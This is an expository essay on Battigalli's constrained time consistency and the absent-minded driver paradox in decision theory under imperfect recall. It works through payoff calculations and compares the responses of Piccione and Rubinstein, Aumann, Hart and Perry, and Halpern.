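# Battigalli's "Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall" and the absent-minded driver

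## The puzzle of 1994 to 1995: a good plan that the driver wants to drop

In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997), the economist Pierpaolo Battigalli proposed a test for whether a forgetful decision maker has reason to abandon a plan while she is carrying it out. He was answering the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who had argued that when people can forget, even the best plan may stop looking best halfway through. Piccione and Rubinstein (1994) first circulated the argument as a working paper in Tel Aviv. A one-page item by Rubinstein (1995) with the same title followed in *Mathematical Social Sciences*. The full paper, *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), came out in *Games and Economic Behavior*, in the same volume as Battigalli's answer. The full paper contains several examples, of which the story of the absent-minded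 driver drew most of the replies.

Late at night, a driver sits in a bar and plans her trip home along a highway. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4 to her. The first leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If she passes both exits, she cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. She is absent-minded and knows it. At an intersection, she cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, or remember whether she has already passed one. The payoffs are utilities in the usual sense, so an even chance of 0 or 4 is worth 2 to her.

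### Trees, information sets and memory

Game theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. The process starts at a root and moves along branches, each of which is an action, until it reaches an end point with a payoff. At every point before the end, either the decision maker or chance picks the branch, and chance does so with fixed probabilities. The driver's tree has two decision points, three end points and no chance moves.

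An information set is a group of decision points that the decision maker cannot tell apart when she is at one of them. The same actions must be available at each point, since otherwise her options would reveal where she was. The driver's two intersections form a single information set with two actions, exit and continue. She therefore cannot plan to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, which is the only way to be certain of getting home.

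A decision maker has imperfect recall if at some point she loses information she had, or forgets what she did. Piccione and Rubinstein make this precise using her "experience" at a decision point, which is the list of information sets she has passed through and actions she has taken to get there, ending with the current information set. Under perfect recall, her experience is the same at every point in an information set. The driver's two intersections are in the same information set, but her experience is "at an intersection" at the first and "at an intersection, continued, at an intersection" at the second.

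Someone who learns the outcome of a coin toss and later cannot recall it has imperfect recall, but she still knows what stage she is at. The driver suffers from absentmindedness, a special case of imperfect recall in which one path passes through the same information set more than once. Battigalli and Generoso point out in *Information Flows and Memory in Games* (2021) that such a player may forget not only which action she took but whether she took one at all. Harold Kuhn, who introduced the notion of perfect recall in the early 1950s, excluded absentmindedness from his definition of a game. John Isbell allowed it again in 1957. According to Hillas and Kvasov's *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein made the case famous under its present name.

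Isbell thought of the decision maker as an organisation whose members share the same interests, act at different times and follow a common set of simple instructions. Piccione and Rubinstein add that a single driver need not have a bad memory, since she might have a perfect picture of every intersection in her mind and still fail to infer that the present one is the seventeenth.

### The driver without a coin

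Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise, so she has only two strategies. If she exits whenever she comes to an intersection, she leaves at the first one and gets 0. If she always continues, she reaches the motel and gets 1. So her best plan at the bar is to continue.

She sets off and reaches an intersection. Because she planned to continue, every trip takes her past both intersections, so she thinks she is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, while keeping to the plan is worth 1, so she would like to exit.

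But this conclusion undermines itself. If she exits at intersections, she would have left the highway at the first one, so she must be at the first one now, where it is better to continue. Whichever pure plan she starts with, she wants to switch to the other when she reaches an intersection. The value of 2 is also suspicious, because no plan she could make at the bar, random or not, has an expected payoff that high.

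In their reply to the critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein maintained that the puzzle has its full force in the version without randomisation. They argued that a decision maker may not have a random device at hand, and that a theory of rational choice should not depend on her having one. Most of the debate has still concerned the version with randomisation, because numbers make the disagreement easier to locate.

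### The driver with a random device

Randomising once, at the bar, does not help her. Whatever the odds, she ends up with a mixture of the payoffs 0 and 1. What does help is a behavioural strategy, a rule giving the probability of each action at each information set, with a fresh random draw at every visit. Let p be the probability that the driver continues. She exits at the first intersection with probability 1 − p and gets 0, exits at the second with probability p(1 − p) and gets 4, and passes both with probability p² and gets 1. Her expected payoff before the trip is

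4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin gives her an expected payoff of 5/4, more than either pure strategy. The highest expected payoff is 4/3, at p = 2/3. This strategy is ex ante optimal, meaning that it is the best one as judged by expected payoff before the first move.

A behavioural strategy can be strictly better than every pure one only when there is absentmindedness, a result that Piccione and Rubinstein credit to Isbell. If each path passes through an information set at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of the actions there, so some single action does at least as well as any mixture. The driver's path can pass through the same information set twice, so his expected payoff has a p² term and can be highest when p is strictly between 0 and 1.

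When the driver arrives at an intersection, she needs a belief about which one it is. Piccione and Rubinstein use frequency beliefs, which weight each point in an information set by how often the strategy leads there. They call such beliefs "consistent" with the strategy, while Battigalli adopts the same rule but calls them "weakly consistent". The driver reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on a fraction p of trips, so the probability that she is now at the first is 1/(1 + p). For p = 2/3, this is 3/5.

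They also found a second rule reasonable, under which the driver takes the probability of each complete route and divides it equally among the intersections on that route. The probability of the first intersection is then 2/3, and the puzzle remains with different numbers. But someone who uses this rule can be exploited. For example, chance might send a traveller, with equal probability, down a left road with one stop or a right road with two. She always drives on, and all three stops look alike. Under the second rule she gives the left road probability 1/2 at every stop, so she accepts a bet that pays $1.10 on the left road and costs $1 on the right. If someone offers her the bet at every stop, she wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. With frequency beliefs she would give the left road probability 1/3 and decline the bet.

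Now let the driver, having planned p = 2/3, reconsider at an intersection. She holds on to her belief of 3/5 and asks which probability q of continuing would be best from here on, supposing that she can set it for this intersection and for any later one. If she is at the first, q is worth 4q − 3q², exactly as at the bar. If she is at the second, it is worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q. Together:

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

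At her planned q = 2/3, this equals 1.6. Its maximum is 1.8, at q = 1/3, so she wants to halve her probability of continuing.

In 900 trips under the original plan, the driver arrives at the first intersection 900 times and at the second 600 times. Using q = 1/3 from the first intersection onwards gives an average payoff of 1, and using it at the second gives 3, so the average over all 1,500 arrivals is 1.8. But her calculation at the intersection counts 600 arrivals at the second intersection, which occur because she continued with probability 2/3 at the first. Had she used 1/3 throughout, there would have been only 300, and her average payoff per trip would have been 1, less than the original plan's 4/3.

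### Time consistency

Piccione and Rubinstein turn the driver's second thoughts into a general criterion. A strategy is time consistent if, at no information set that she reaches with positive probability when following it, would any other strategy for the rest of the problem give a higher expected payoff. (Battigalli calls these information sets "relevant".) In symbols, take a strategy b, a relevant information set X and beliefs μ consistent with b. Write π(z | h, b) for the probability of ending at z when one starts from h and follows b, and u(z) for the payoff at z. Then b is time consistent if, for every relevant X and every alternative strategy b′,

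Σ μ(h) Σ π(z | h, b) u(z) ≥ Σ μ(h) Σ π(z | h, b′) u(z),

where the outer sums run over the points h in X and the inner sums over the end points z. The belief μ is the same on both sides and comes from the old strategy b. The new strategy b′, by contrast, governs everything the decision maker does from now on, including what she does if she comes back to X.

If the driver planned to continue with probability p, she believes with probability 1/(1 + p) that she is at the first intersection, and she now prefers to continue with probability q = (4 − 3p)/6. She is content with her plan only if q = p, which gives p = 4/9. The only time consistent strategy is therefore to exit with probability 5/9.

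| Planned probability of continuing | Expected payoff before the trip | Belief that she is at the first intersection | Probability she would prefer on reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 32/27 | 9/13 | 4/9 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Before the trip, the strategy that passes the test has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19. That is less than the best plan's 4/3, and even less than the expected payoff from tossing a fair coin. A driver who picked a plan because she would never want to revise it would therefore lower her expected payoff.

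The original papers contain two slips in these figures. Near the end of their discussion of the driver, Piccione and Rubinstein give the optimal strategy as exiting with probability 2/3, although they had correctly given 1/3 earlier. In their reply, they imagine a computer program that works out the driver's strategy and, at each intersection, lets her either run the result or replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. They write that the only output she would never want to replace is to continue with probability 5/9. The correct probability is 4/9, and they state the strategy correctly earlier in the same reply, as exiting with probability 5/9.

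This cannot happen under perfect recall, where, by a classical result, a strategy is ex ante optimal if and only if it is time consistent. Suppose a decision maker finds a better way to continue from some information set. Because she remembers how she got there, she could have included the improvement in her original plan without changing what she does on any other path. Her chance of reaching that information set would have been the same, so the plan's expected payoff would have risen by the gain multiplied by that chance. The original plan was therefore not optimal. Conversely, nothing she does affects which information set she reaches first, so a plan that she cannot improve at any of the possible first information sets is ex ante optimal.

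The driver's optimal plan fails the test because the plan affects how likely she is to be at each point of the information set where she reviews it. An optimal plan can also fail the test without absentmindedness, as in another example by Piccione and Rubinstein.

Economists had long known that people sometimes abandon their own plans, usually because their tastes change or they learn the outcome of a chance event. The driver wants the same things on the road as in the bar, and reaching an intersection tells her nothing new, because she knew before leaving that she would reach one. Piccione and Rubinstein found the example paradoxical because two principles that both seem sensible conflict in it. The first is that a person who has chosen an optimal plan need not check it again unless her information or preferences have changed. The second is that she should at every moment do what maximises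 her expected payoff, given her beliefs at the time.

They called committing to the ex ante optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. One way out they mentioned was to give up maximising expected payoff in such cases. In Leonard Savage's theory of choice, a state of the world does not depend on what the agent does, but being at the second intersection depends on what the driver did at the first.

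Their criterion assumes that the driver, once she has stopped to think, can commit herself to a new course for the rest of the journey. They also conceded that this expectation is naive if she knows she may revise the plan again at the next intersection. Battigalli kept their rule for beliefs but objected to how much control they gave the driver.

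## Battigalli's proposal, 1995 to 1997: what an agent can change midway

Battigalli argued from a modified version of an example by Piccione and Rubinstein. The example has no absentmindedness, so ordinary conditional probability is enough to determine what the agent should believe.

The agent can stop at once and get 3, or play on. If she plays on, chance moves left or right (l or r) with equal probability. She sees the result and either exits with 2 or goes down. If she goes down, she forgets what chance did and has to choose Left or Right. She gets 5 for Left after l, 6 for Right after r, and 0 for a mismatch.

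Her best plan is to play on, exit after l, go down after r, and then choose Right. Its expected payoff is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 6 = 4. If chance plays l, the plan has her exit for 2. The standard test of time consistency compares this with everything she could do in the rest of the problem, including going down and choosing Left, which gives 5. The best plan therefore fails the test. Every other plan in the example fails too, so no plan is time consistent.

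Battigalli asked how the agent could plan to choose Left. Her original plan also leads to the final choice, after r, so she will see nothing unexpected when she gets there. She will believe that she has kept to the plan, conclude that chance moved right, and choose Right. Going down after l would therefore get her 0. She could gain from going down only if she could change what she will believe later, and the problem gives her no way to do that.

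### The constrained test

Battigalli's weaker test, constrained time consistency, includes this limit in its definition. When the agent reconsiders at a relevant information set, she may change her present action and her choices at information sets that the plan rules out. At every other information set the plan can lead to, she expects to follow the plan.

To put this in symbols, Battigalli calls two strategies equivalent if they give every end point the same probability. They then have the same relevant information sets and prescribe the same behaviour there, so they can differ only at information sets that neither of them can reach. A plan is what equivalent strategies have in common. With μ, π and u as before, a strategy b is constrained time consistent if, for every relevant information set X, every action a available there and every strategy b′ equivalent to b,

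Σ μ(h) Σ π(z | h, b) u(z) ≥ Σ μ(h) Σ π(z | (h, a), b′) u(z),

where (h, a) is the point that the agent comes to by taking action a at h. In the standard test b′ can be any strategy at all, whereas here the agent takes one action of her choice and then follows a strategy that agrees with b wherever b can lead. If she comes back to X later, she again acts as b prescribes.

The best plan in the example passes this test. At the start, stopping would give her 3 instead of 4. After l, going down would lead to Right and a payoff of 0, so she exits. After r, going down gives her 6, but exiting would give her only 2. At the final choice she is sure that chance moved right, so she prefers Right.

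An inferior plan also passes, in which she goes down after l, exits after r, and chooses Left at the bottom. Its expected payoff is 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 2 = 3.5. After r, she would like to go down and choose Right for 6. But she expects to choose Left at the bottom, because under this plan she gets there only after l, so going down would get her 0.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Standard test | Constrained test |
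|---|---|---|---|
| Exit after l; go down after r and choose Right | 4 | fails | passes |
| Go down after l and choose Left; exit after r | 3.5 | fails | passes |
| Stop at once | 3 | fails | fails |
| Go down in both cases and choose Right | 3 | fails | fails |
| Exit in both cases | 2 | fails | fails |

The constrained test therefore cannot replace the search for a best plan. It checks only whether an agent who has adopted a plan has a reason to abandon it along the way. An agent who has settled on the plan worth 3.5 has no such reason, because to do better she would have to change her behaviour at two relevant information sets at once.

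Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, place Battigalli's approach between one extreme where the agent controls only her immediate action and another where she can plan everything that follows. Battigalli gives her control over part of the future, and the plan she started with determines which part.

### A plan as a way of coordinating expectations

Battigalli defended this boundary by treating a plan as both a "book of instructions" and a way to coordinate what the agent expects at different information sets. When she reaches a relevant information set, she uses the plan to work out what she probably did earlier. He argued that she should use it in the same way to predict what she will do at other relevant information sets.

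Piccione and Rubinstein accept the backward-looking half of this, since their rule for beliefs assumes that the agent has followed her strategy so far. In the example, that rule makes her certain at the final choice that chance moved right. Yet in their test, after l, she counts on choosing Left there, which would mean acting against the beliefs that the same rule will give her. This is a good reason to think that the payoff of 5 she expects from going down is not available to her.

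The point is easier to see with a team. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated bridge partners as a single forgetful player. North and South want the same thing, but neither sees the other's cards, and their conventional signals form part of a joint strategy. Battigalli divides his example between two such partners. Player II makes the final choice between Left and Right, and Player I makes all the others. They agree on the best plan, and then chance moves left. Player I cannot tell Player II this. If she goes down, Player II will take it as the agreed sign that chance moved right, and will therefore choose Right.

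If the agent reaches an information set that the plan rules out, she can see that something has departed from the plan, so the plan no longer determines what she should expect. She may at least hope that her later self will work out that a new plan is in force. Battigalli therefore lets her choose her behaviour at these information sets freely when she considers a change.

### What Battigalli proved

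Under perfect recall, the constrained test and the standard test accept the same strategies. When a plan does not randomise, every information set the agent reaches after departing from it is one that the plan rules out, because she remembers the departure. The restriction therefore leaves her free to change her behaviour there. If some new course is better than the plan, the gain must arise at one or more of the points where she first departs from the plan, and the constrained test detects it there. Since time consistency and optimality coincide under perfect recall, constrained time consistency coincides with them too.

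Every ex ante optimal strategy still passes the constrained test under imperfect recall. Without absentmindedness, this is because the agent could have put any improvement into her original strategy, as with the standard test under perfect recall. The constrained test lets her change only her action at one relevant information set X and her behaviour at information sets that the plan rules out. These changes do not affect paths that avoid X, because under the plan those paths never reach the other information sets where she changes her behaviour.

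This argument does not work for the change the standard test recommends in the example. If the agent plans from the outset to go down after l and choose Left at the bottom, she will also choose Left after r. Her payoff rises from 2 to 5 when chance moves left but falls from 6 to 0 when chance moves right, so her expected payoff drops from 4 to 2.5.

Battigalli's own proof also covers absentmindedness. It uses another way of limiting the agent's control, which Piccione and Rubinstein set out in their original paper. They treat the decision maker as several selves who act at different times and want the same thing. A strategy is a modified multiselves equilibrium if the agent cannot gain by changing a single action at any relevant information set while all other actions stay fixed. The word "modified" refers to how the definition handles absentmindedness, which is to hold fixed even the actions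 at later visits to the same information set. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every optimal strategy is such an equilibrium.

Battigalli showed that a strategy is constrained time consistent exactly when every strategy equivalent to it is a modified multiselves equilibrium. The two tests differ only in how they treat behaviour that the plan rules out, which a modified multiselves equilibrium holds fixed while the agent considers a new action. Checking every equivalent strategy amounts to letting her choose that behaviour too. Since any strategy equivalent to an optimal one is also optimal, every optimal strategy is constrained time consistent.

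The plan to stop at once for a payoff of 3 shows the difference. Suppose the agent plans to stop and expects that, if she played on, she would exit after both l and r. Playing on would then be worth 2, so she has no reason to change any single action, and her strategy is a modified multiselves equilibrium. If she instead expects that she would exit after l but go down after r and choose Right, playing on would be worth 4, so she should not stop. The two strategies are equivalent, but only the first is an equilibrium, so the plan to stop fails the constrained test.

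Another defect of the first strategy is that it relies on a foolish expectation, because whatever odds the agent puts on choosing Left or Right at the bottom, going down must be worth more than 2 after at least one of the chance moves. To exclude such cases, Battigalli defined a modified multiselves sequential equilibrium, in which no single action is worth changing at any information set, including those the plan rules out. The agent's beliefs at those information sets come from strategies that give every action at least some small probability, as that minimum shrinks to zero.

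Battigalli proved that every constrained time consistent strategy is equivalent to a modified multiselves sequential equilibrium. The proof fixes the agent's choices at relevant information sets, apart from small probabilities of doing something else, and finds an equilibrium for the remaining choices. As those probabilities go to zero, this gives reasonable behaviour at the information sets that the plan rules out. Adding this behaviour doesn't make the plan inconsistent, because a constrained time consistent plan remains so whatever the agent would do at those sets.

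Two of these results do not hold in reverse. First, a constrained time consistent strategy need not be optimal, as the plan worth 3.5 shows. This can happen even if the agent forgets only her own actions. In an example by Piccione and Rubinstein, the decision maker chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r. The best strategy is R and r, but no change to a single action improves on L and l, so that plan also passes Battigalli's test. The standard test does better here, since Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, without absentmindedness, time consistency and optimality coincide if the decision maker never forgets what she knew about chance moves. Battigalli acknowledged that his test can accept inferior plans even in this class of problems. Second, a modified multiselves sequential equilibrium need not be constrained time consistent. This failure depends on what an agent can signal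 to herself.

### Signalling a new plan

In Battigalli's third example, the agent can end the problem at once with action T, or choose L or R. After L or R, without knowing which she chose, she picks l, c or r. The best plan is R followed by r. One payoff, x, is at most 9.

Suppose she has planned T for some unexplained reason. If she left that plan, she might later be unsure whether she had chosen L or R, and therefore pick c. If she expects this, she has no reason to leave T, and T and c together form a modified multiselves sequential equilibrium.

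But T fails the constrained test. The plan rules out reaching the second decision, so the agent may count on choosing r there. Battigalli reasons that if she does reach it, she can infer that she has dropped T, presumably for something better. The best plan is R and r, so she should choose r. Game theorists call this forward induction, which means treating an unexpected move as deliberate and asking what its purpose could have been. Sequential equilibrium instead treats unexpected moves as independent mistakes.

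How convincing this is depends on x:

- If x is below 8, L is strictly dominated, which means that another first action is better whatever the agent does later. She can rule out L, so she should choose r. The same reasoning would work between two separate people.
- If x is between 8 and 9, L is no longer dominated, and Battigalli had less confidence in the signal. But R and r is still the only optimal plan, which may make it stand out.
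- If x is exactly 9, L and l is as good as R and r, so leaving T does not reveal which of them she meant. Battigalli thought that T and c was then plausible for two players with common interests, and somewhat less so for a single person.

T fails the constrained test in all three cases. In general, if the agent knows when she is at the start of a problem and can end it immediately, a plan to do so passes only if it is optimal. Because such a plan rules out everything that would follow, she is free to replan all of it.

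The first example contains a similar case. Suppose the agent plans to stop for 3 and expects that if she played on, she would always go down after l, go down after r with probability 5/6, and choose Left with probability 2/3. At the bottom, she would give l a probability of 6/11, so Left and Right would each be worth 30/11. After l, going down would be worth 10/3, more than exiting. After r, going down and exiting would both be worth 2. Playing on would be worth 8/3, so she stops. She would gain nothing by changing any single action, although a plan worth 4 is available.

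### Remembering the plan

All of this depends on the agent remembering the plan she chose at the outset, an assumption Battigalli stated but did not formalise. She may forget what chance did or what she did herself, but if she forgot the plan, she could not use it to interpret the past or to recognise a departure from it. In an earlier manuscript from 1995, Battigalli argued that agents who do not remember their plan need a different approach, under which T should not be excluded when x is 9.

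The computer scientists Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, show how much the assumption matters. They take Piccione and Rubinstein's version of the forgotten chance move, in which exiting gives a payoff of 2, and make it symmetrical. Matching the chance move now gives 3 and a mismatch gives −6. Going down only after l and choosing Left has an expected payoff of 2.5, as does going down only after r and choosing Right. An agent who forgets which of these plans she picked does not know whether to choose Left or Right once she has gone down. If she guesses with equal odds, going down has an expected payoff of −1.5, so a prudent agent might exit in both cases and accept 2.

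### The artillery objection

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that Battigalli's concept suits a team whose members have trouble communicating. But they objected that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. In their example, one officer can see the enemy and another commands the artillery. The first may be unable to describe the enemy's position but still able to tell the second whether to open fire. Likewise, a person may receive a situation report too detailed to memorise but still remember what she concluded she should do next.

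Such people exist, and Battigalli's version of the example does not describe them correctly. But he answers in his introduction that if the agent can influence her later beliefs in this way, the model should include that possibility, and "the decision problem would be different." If she can leave herself the order "Left" after l and "Right" after r, she can go down in both cases, for an expected payoff of 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 6 = 5.5, and this plan passes both tests. She cannot do this in the original tree, because the order would let her distinguish two points in the same information set. Piccione and Rubinstein had written that a complete model should specify how far she can use what she knows after the chance move to influence her final choice. They thought the standard tree left this open, while Battigalli thought the information set settled it.

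Halpern and Pass reach a similar conclusion about changes of plan. They argue that switching is pointless if the agent will not remember the switch, and that she is in a different game if she will. They model that game by adding a small probability that she can reconsider after seeing chance's move, and by assuming that she remembers any new plan. After l, she goes down and chooses Left if she can reconsider, and otherwise exits as originally planned. Both responses are part of a single strategy that is optimal from the start.

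## The driver in 1996 and 1997: Battigalli beside Aumann, Hart and Perry

The driver hardly figures in Battigalli's paper. The 1995 version considered only problems without absentmindedness, and in the published version Battigalli refers readers to other authors for the special difficulties absentmindedness raises. His definition still needs a rule for what an agent should expect if she may return to her current information set. He adopted a rule that Piccione and Rubinstein had proposed with some scepticism and that Aumann, Hart and Perry had defended in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). He found it consistent with the usual way of modelling deviations in game theory, but wrote of the dispute itself, "We do not have anything to add to this discussion."

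Under this rule, the driver can change what she does at the present intersection, but her behaviour at the other one stays as planned. Battigalli also lets an agent change her behaviour at information sets that her plan never reaches, but the driver has only one information set, and every plan reaches it. For her, constrained time consistency is therefore the same as modified multiselves equilibrium.

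### Changing one action

Suppose the driver has planned to continue with probability 2/3, so she believes with probability 3/5 that she is at the first intersection. If she exits now, she gets 0 at the first and 4 at the second:

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

If she continues from the first, she comes to the second, where she exits with probability 1/3 and continues with probability 2/3. That is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If she continues from the second, she gets 1. Together:

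3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two actions are equally good, so any mixture of them is equally good too, and the optimal plan passes the test. Piccione and Rubinstein did this calculation in their original paper and thanked Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson for discussions that helped shape that part.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote out the payoff for any plan, in a draft that is also called *The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz, 2008). If the driver continues with probability q now and with probability p at the other intersection, she expects

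(4q − 6pq + 4p) / (1 + p).

She therefore gains (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) by continuing for certain instead of exiting. She wants to continue for certain if p is below 2/3 and to exit for certain if p is above 2/3, so she is content with her plan only when p is 2/3.

The numerator, 4 − 6p, is the slope of her expected payoff before the trip, 4p − 3p². The denominator, 1 + p, is the average number of intersections she visits per trip. Suppose she raises her probability of continuing by a tiny amount at both intersections. At the first, which she always reaches, continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting. At the second, which she reaches with probability p, continuing is worth 3 less. Her payoff per trip therefore changes at the rate (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p. Frequency beliefs use the same weights, 1 and p, but divide them by their sum, so the gain she sees at an intersection is the slope divided by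 the average number of visits.

At p = 2/3 the slope is zero, so she sees no gain from deviating. In 900 trips she reaches the first intersection 900 times, where continuing is worth 2 more than exiting, and the second 600 times, where it is worth 3 less. The gains and losses are both 1,800, so they cancel. In a problem where the best plan is always to take one action, the slope need not be zero, but it cannot favour the other action.

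Schwarz wrote that the calculation works only for particular numbers, and that no strategy would pass if the first exit also led to a motel worth 1. This is a slip. The expected payoff before the trip would then be 1 + 3p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/2. With that plan, the driver believes with probability 2/3 that she is at the first intersection, where continuing is worth 1.5 more than exiting. At the second it is worth 3 less. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss again cancel out.

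### Why both beliefs and control matter

Frequency beliefs alone do not solve the puzzle. Piccione and Rubinstein also used them, and their driver still wanted to abandon the optimal plan when she could also set her behaviour at later visits.

Letting the driver choose only her current action does not guarantee that she will keep to the optimal plan either. Piccione and Rubinstein's second rule for beliefs divides the probability of each route equally among the intersections on it, which gives what they call "Z-consistent" beliefs. Under this rule, a driver following the optimal plan, p = 2/3, gives the first intersection probability 2/3. Continuing now is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, and exiting is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, so she would rather continue for certain. Piccione and Rubinstein noted that the optimal plan fails the one-action test with these beliefs.

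The computer scientist Joseph Halpern reached the optimal plan differently, in a reply published in the same volume. As Piccione and Rubinstein summarise it, a driver who reviews her strategy believes that she is at the first intersection. She can then fully control the rest of the trip without wanting to change her plan, because she faces the same problem she solved at the bar. But if she held this belief and controlled only one action, she would always want to continue, since continuing from the first intersection is worth at least 1 and exiting is worth 0.

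The table shows the probability of continuing that leaves the driver content under each combination, with its expected payoff before the trip in brackets.

| Belief at an intersection | She controls this visit and later ones | She controls this visit only |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency beliefs | 4/9 (1.19) | 2/3 (1.33) |
| Z-consistent beliefs | 1/2 (1.25) | about 0.74 (1.32) |
| Certain that this is the first intersection | 2/3 (1.33) | 1 (1.00) |

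Piccione and Rubinstein found Halpern's belief hard to justify. The driver might infer from wanting to change her plan that she is at the first intersection, since she would have changed it at the first opportunity. But then she should also draw an inference when she is satisfied with the plan, and in that case she might well be at the second.

### Aumann, Hart and Perry's two premises

Battigalli used the one-action calculation as a convention, whereas Aumann, Hart and Perry argued that it is the correct way to reason at an intersection. Their argument has two premises. First, the driver at one intersection can determine her action only there. Second, "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other", and she knows this.

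Because of the first premise, she holds p fixed while she considers different values of q. Because of the second, she can settle only on a q equal to p. Aumann, Hart and Perry call a strategy that meets both conditions "action-optimal", and they call the ex ante optimal strategy "planning-optimal". Since every planning-optimal strategy is also action-optimal, they concluded that the example contains "no paradox or inconsistency", although the driver's considerations at the bar and on the road differ. In the abstract of their discussion paper (1996), they first called Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis "unsound", then softened this to "questionable" after a revision in December 1996.

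A model by the economist Itzhak Gilboa shows what the second premise contributes. He replaced the driver with two agents who are equally likely to come to the first intersection, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, they continue with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that the game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who exits comes second, and they get 4; otherwise they get 0. Their average of 2 is more than a single driver can get from any plan, because he cannot act as one agent at the first intersection and as the other at the second.

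### A road with three intersections

Aumann, Hart and Perry also showed that an action-optimal strategy need not be planning-optimal. In their example, described by a pseudonymous blogger on the forum LessWrong (dadadarren, 2021, in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*), the road has three intersections that look alike. The exits are worth 7, 0 and 22 in order, and passing all three is worth 2. The expected payoff before the trip is

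7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

This is highest at p = 0, where the driver takes the first exit and gets 7. The plan passes the one-action test because she knows that she is at the first intersection, and if she continued, she would exit at the second and get 0. But the plans with p = 7/30 and p = 1/2 also pass, because the slope is zero at both points.

| Probability of continuing | Expected payoff before the trip | Expected payoff as judged at an intersection |
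|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | about 6.31 | about 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 50/7, or about 7.14 |

If she has planned p = 1/2, she gives the three intersections probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Compared with exiting, continuing lowers her expected payoff by 1 at the first, raises it by 12 at the second and lowers it by 20 at the third. Weighted by her beliefs, these changes sum to zero. The test also accepts p = 7/30, although changing p slightly at all three intersections, in either direction, would raise her expected payoff. It accepts this plan because the payoff curve is level at a local minimum, just as it is at a maximum.

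Aumann, Hart and Perry thought that the driver should choose among these three plans before she sets out, not on the road. She has to coordinate what she does at different intersections, and her absent-mindedness prevents her from doing this once she is driving. She should choose p = 0, but if she chose one of the other two plans by mistake, she should carry it out.

dadadarren finds this explanation ad hoc, since at an intersection the plan with p = 1/2 seems to be worth 50/7, which is more than 7. But the figure of 50/7 applies to a driver who has been following that plan and may already have passed the first exit or two. It is an average over arrivals at intersections, so trips that reach the third intersection, which are worth 12 on average, count three times. A driver who planned always to exit knows that she is at the first intersection. If she switched to p = 1/2 for the rest of the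 trip, she would expect 6.5. She would therefore keep to her plan even if she had all the control that Piccione and Rubinstein give her.

The need for coordination answers another of Schwarz's objections to the one-action calculation. In the original problem, a driver who is sure that she continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection is indifferent between all her options at this one. Schwarz asks how she can then be sure she would choose 2/3 at the other. The calculation alone gives her no reason to be sure, but she has a reason if she made a plan at the bar and still remembers it.

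This is close to Battigalli's view that a plan coordinates what an agent expects of herself. He applied it to different information sets, while Aumann, Hart and Perry applied it to repeated visits to the same one. Neither test can single out the best plan. Battigalli's accepted a plan worth 3.5 when one worth 4 was available, and Aumann, Hart and Perry's accepts p = 1/2 on the longer road.

### The passenger

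Even a driver who never wants to change her plan values the trip at 4/3 at the bar and 8/5 at an intersection, which is odd because she always knew that she would reach one. Halpern and Adam Grove observed that she would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip when she is at the bar, but would refuse it on the road.

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) responded to an editor's question about their paper by separating this oddity from the question of whether to keep a plan. Their passenger has no control over the car, which exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections that she cannot tell apart. At the start and at each intersection, someone offers her a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start the chance of this is 1/4, so she would lose $5 on average. At an intersection, she believes with probability 2/3 that she is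 at the first, so the chance is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and she expects to gain $3.33. She therefore refuses the ticket at the start but buys it at an intersection, although she has learned nothing new.

Her behaviour is nevertheless sensible. If she buys at every intersection, half the time she holds one losing ticket, a quarter of the time two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time two winning ones. Her average gain per trip is

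1/2 × (−$30) + 1/4 × (−$60) + 1/4 × $140 = $5.

This is $3.33 for each of the 1.5 intersections she visits on average, so buying at intersections is both the right plan and the right action. Buying a ticket at the start is different because she does it exactly once per trip. Aumann and colleagues add an example without absentmindedness, in which the chance of winning rises from 1/3 at the start to 1/2 at two later information sets, and the passenger is sure to reach both. A change in what a trip seems to be worth therefore does not show that the traveller should change her plan.

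### What Battigalli adds

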